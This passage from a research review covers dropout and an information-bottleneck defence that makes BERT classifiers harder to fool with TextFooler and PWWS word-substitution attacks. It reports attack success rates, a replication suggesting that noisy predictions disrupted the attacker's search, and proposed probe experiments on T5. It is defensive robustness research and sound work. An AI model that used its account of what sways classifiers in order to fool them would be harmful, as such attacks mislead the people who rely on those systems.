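Heavy dropout can also harm classification, even though a classifier makes only one decision. On the factual items, it cut the models' advantage over guessing by about nine tenths, from 30.4 points to 3.3. At the usual rate of 0.1, the models lost only 1.2 points on average. Both tasks were classification, however, and Caiado and Hahsler expect that generation might behave differently because it takes many steps.

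### How losing information can help

Some information about a text does not help a classifier. An attacker exploits details that sway the classifier but hardly affect a human reader, such as the difference between "Great" and "Grande", so a model that discards such details should be harder to fool.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, trained BERT to do this. They inserted a narrow layer between BERT's output and the classifier. Its output $T$ should contain as much information as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the text $X$, which means minimising

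$$-I(Y;T) + \beta\, I(X;T)$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours discarding information. Neither term is easy to compute, so the usual classification loss replaces the first, and a penalty replaces the second. The penalty is the divergence between the distribution of $T$ for a given text and a reference bell curve. If $T$ had the same distribution for every text, it would reveal nothing about the text, and the penalty could be zero. On average, the penalty is at least $I(X;T)$, so keeping it low also limits the information $T$ carries about the text.

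The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The attacker used TextFooler and could change at most 15% of the words.

| Texts | Clean, BERT | Clean, bottleneck | Attacked, BERT | Attacked, bottleneck | Attacked, bottleneck and FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 40.4 |
| AG News | 94.5 | 94.2 | 9.1 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| IMDB | 91.5 | 91.5 | 0.8 | 52.2 | 64.3 |

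Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the discarded information was mostly not needed to predict the label. Even when the attacker could change any number of words in an SST-2 example, the bottleneck raised accuracy under attack from 5.6% to 21.1%.

As Zhang and colleagues increased $\beta$ on SST-2, accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. At $\beta = 5$, the representations of positive and negative sentences had moved close together, so a small change could push a sentence across the boundary. At $\beta = 10$, clean accuracy dropped significantly as well. Making the layer too narrow also reduced accuracy under attack.

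Shen and colleagues got weaker results when they tested a bottleneck together with FreeLB on Amazon reviews. Against this model, TextFooler succeeded on 49.7% of correctly classified reviews and PWWS on 53.9%, compared with 47.5% and 61.3% against ordinary BERT. Nearly a third of the TextFooler texts that had fooled the bottleneck model failed when resubmitted, so the model's predictions must have varied randomly at test time. Some of the gain in the original experiments could therefore have come from noisy scores that disrupted the attacker's search.

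Even if the bottleneck works as intended, it differs from dropout because it learns during training which information to discard. Dropout discards information at random, so it can lose information about the label along with the attacker's details. Dropout also rarely removes those details permanently, as the success of repeated submissions against the Amazon classifier suggests.

A translation model can discard much less of its input than a sentiment classifier can, because it has to translate even the words that don't affect a review's sentiment. A bottleneck strong enough to remove the attacker's changes would probably remove parts of the source text as well.

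### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Lost information, accumulating errors and strict scoring could all contribute to the harm. The most direct way to measure the information loss is to probe the encoder. A researcher would run T5's encoder on the same texts at dropout rates of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, then train two small networks on its states at each rate, one to predict a label and one to reconstruct the source text. Both networks should use the same dropout patterns. They should also be trained on the noisy states, because a decoder trained only on clean ones can exaggerate the loss, as Vec2Text's failure on noisy vectors shows.

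The loss of each probe also gives a minimum for the remaining information. If the probe that reconstructs the text has an average loss of $\ell$ bits, then

$$I(X;\tilde{Z}) \ge H(X) - \ell$$

Adilova and colleagues cite the same kind of bound for labels. A poor probe makes the minimum too low, so the researcher should also try larger probes. Unless the results for both tasks are corrected for guessing, the label probe will look more robust than it is.

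A researcher could test whether errors accumulate by giving the decoder the static model's own words at every step and counting how often dropout changes the next word. The researcher would then let the decoder write freely, count again, and compare the two counts at each position. Using the same encoder states throughout would show the effect of the encoder's dropout, and fresh dropout in the decoder could be tested separately.

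*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measures the average similarity between translations of the same sentence generated with dropout on. Human ratings would show how much the differences between these translations matter to readers. If similarity falls quickly as the dropout rate rises but the ratings stay level, most of the differences are harmless.

| Measurement | Lost information | Accumulating errors | Strict scoring |
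|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on encoder states | Source words become unrecoverable at lower dropout rates than labels | Both probes keep most of their accuracy | Both probes keep most of their accuracy |
| Next word after the static model's own words | Many choices change, including clear ones | Few choices change at any position | Changes occur mainly between near-equal words |
| Free writing | Errors are common from the first words | Errors become more common with each word | Wording changes, but human ratings hardly fall |

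All of these tests should use the same model for classification and generation. T5 can write a label such as "positive" as a word, so a researcher could have it classify and translate the same review with the same units dropped each time.
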